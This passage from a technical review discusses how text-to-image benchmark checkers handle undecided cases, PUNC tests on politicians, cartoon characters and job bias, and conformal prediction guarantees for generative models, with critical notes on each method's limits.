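| System | Pass | Decided | Passes among decided cases | Undecided because of a missing object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
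| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 11.8% | 23.8% | 49.5% | 56.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 with BoxDiff | 40.4% | 42.5% | 95.0% | 45.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 with GLIGEN | 51.6% | 52.0% | 99.3% | 38.3% |

BoxDiff and GLIGEN guide the generator with boxes for the objects. GLIGEN's 99.3% pass rate covers only the decided images, which are about half of the total. Even if every decision was right, its true pass rate could be anywhere from 51.6% to 99.6%, depending on how many of the undecided images would pass. For plain Stable Diffusion 1.5, the range is 11.8% to 88.0%.

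In most of the undecided cases, the detector didn't find an object. It may have overlooked the object, or the generator may not have drawn it, which is a clear failure. The checker abstains either way, so the percentage among decided cases leaves out some of the worst images. Abstaining makes the doubt visible, but the results still depend on the detector. Rostane acknowledges that the benchmark partly measures how easy the objects are to detect.

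To set the checker's thresholds, one person labelled 200 images. Rostane then searched for the settings that minimised

$$J = 10F + 2R + 0.5(1 - C)$$

Here $F$ is the share of confident passes that the person labelled as failures, $R$ is the error rate, and $C$ is the share of images on which the checker makes a confident decision. The weights explicitly set how much worse a false pass is than an undecided image. The chosen margin and confidence threshold were both the highest values in the search, so even stricter settings might have done better. The evaluation also used the same 200 images, which probably makes the result look too good.

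One image is also a poor guide to a prompt, because results often differ among the four images generated for it. With plain Stable Diffusion 1.5, at least one image passed for 34% of the prompts, but all four passed for only 1%. For GLIGEN, the figures were 78.5% and 21.5%. Some of this variation comes from abstentions, but a score for the prompt would still have to predict results that vary this much.

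### Politicians, cartoon characters and jobs

Franchi and colleagues suggest several uses for PUNC beyond warning about bad images. They present their test with political leaders as a step towards preventing deepfakes, and they ran a similar test to see whether generators reproduce copyrighted characters. In both tests, they used the captioning model Molmo only to check whether the person or character was in the image.

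For the copyright test, they wrote 100 prompts for each of four characters: Mickey Mouse, Donald Duck, Darth Vader and Pikachu. Across the four generators, Molmo recognised the characters in 80% to 100% of the images. (The results table lists 8% for Donald Duck with Stable Diffusion 1.5, but the averages in the same table are only possible if the figure is 80%.)

Recognition is less reliable for politicians. Molmo recognised Olaf Scholz in all the real photos of him, but only 55% of the photos it identified as Scholz showed him. For Giorgia Meloni, this share was 61%. Molmo recognised Scholz in 78% to 88% of generated images, but these rates may be too high because a generated image of a stranger might count as a success.

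These experiments test whether a concept is present in the images. They don't test PUNC's uncertainty score, but the two are connected, because averaging the answers over many prompts estimates how often the generator succeeds, and one minus that rate is its expected error for the concept. This requires naming the concept in advance and generating many images of it.

For deepfakes and copyright, low uncertainty is also the warning sign, since copyright holders worry about generators that reliably draw Mickey Mouse. A low success rate is less conclusive, because it may mean that the model hasn't learned the character or only that these particular prompts didn't work.

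In the bias experiment, the prompts specified a person's gender, race and one of 13 jobs, and a vision-language model checked whether the image matched. Stable Diffusion 1.5 got the race right in only a third of cases for basketball players and rap singers. PixArt-Σ got it right in 83% of cases for basketball players and 67% for rap singers, and had difficulty generating white people in both jobs.

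All the percentages for individual jobs are multiples of one sixth, which matches the six combinations of two genders and three races. Each figure may therefore depend on only six images, too few to compare jobs reliably. As with the politicians, the experiment measures whether images match a specified attribute. If a model draws a white rap singer badly every time, that is evidence of bias even if the uncertainty score would be low.

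### Guarantees from labelled examples

Conformal prediction is a family of methods for choosing a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conf-Gen*, extend it to generative models. Let $\lambda$ be a setting that makes the system more cautious as it increases, and let $A_i(\lambda)$ be 1 if the system's response to calibration example $i$ is acceptable and 0 if not. The method picks the smallest $\lambda$ for which

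$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i(\lambda) \ge \frac{n+1}{n}\,\gamma$$

Under certain conditions, the response to a new prompt is then acceptable with a probability of at least $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 90% and there are 99 examples, at least 90 of the 99 responses must be acceptable. This is slightly more than 90%, to allow for the new response. Even if the new response is unacceptable, at least 90 of the 100 responses are acceptable, and the new prompt is equally likely to be any of the 100.

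One application is a chatbot that decides when it has asked enough clarifying questions. A language model rates how ambiguous the user's question is. If the rating is above a cutoff, the chatbot asks for another detail. Otherwise, it answers. Calibration sets the cutoff so that the final question is unambiguous with the desired probability. In tests on ClariQ, a collection of questions and clarifications, the chatbot asked more questions when the target probability was higher, but it did not always ask the maximum number.

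Scores can also help avoid images copied from the training data. In one application, a language model takes prompts for which Stable Diffusion 1.5 nearly reproduces a training image and changes more and more of their words. The score is the size of the difference between the noise predictions with and without the prompt, because a large difference is a sign of memorisation. The system outputs the first image whose score is low enough.

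Ten people judged whether each image was a copy, and the guarantee applies to the average share who say it isn't. Irrelevant images also count as acceptable, so a system could meet the target with images unrelated to the prompt. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues therefore counted irrelevant images separately and found that many of the acceptable images still matched the original content.

Other conformal methods return several outputs and guarantee that at least one is probably right. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* (2025) predicts how many samples the model will need to produce a correct one, which also measures how difficult the prompt is. Using the model's hidden state for the prompt can greatly reduce how often this method abstains. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) adds an option called "everything else" for when the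 right answer may not be among the samples.

Conformal methods can use uncertainty scores such as semantic entropy, and a better score means fewer abstentions or shorter lists of outputs. The guarantee holds even if the score is poor, but the system then has to abstain so often or list so many outputs that it is of little use. In *Conf-Gen*, for instance, abstaining can count as acceptable, so a system that always abstains meets the target.

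The calibration examples need labels, even though new prompts don't need reference samples. If a language model provides the labels, the guarantee holds only relative to those labels, which may include errors the model shares with the generator.

The calibration examples and the new prompt must also be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. This condition fails if users start asking about subjects that were rare during calibration, which is when a warning would be most useful.

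The guarantee is also an average over prompts, so a system can meet a 90% target while failing on every unfamiliar prompt. For example, if 95% of prompts are familiar and the system succeeds on 95% of those, its overall success rate is 90.25%. A developer could calibrate separately for each language or subject, but only for groups identified in advance and with enough labelled examples.

Franchi, Mei, Loaiza-Ganem and their colleagues all tested their methods on fixed collections of prompts. Prompts in a real service change over time, so its developers would have to keep labelling new ones and adjusting the threshold.
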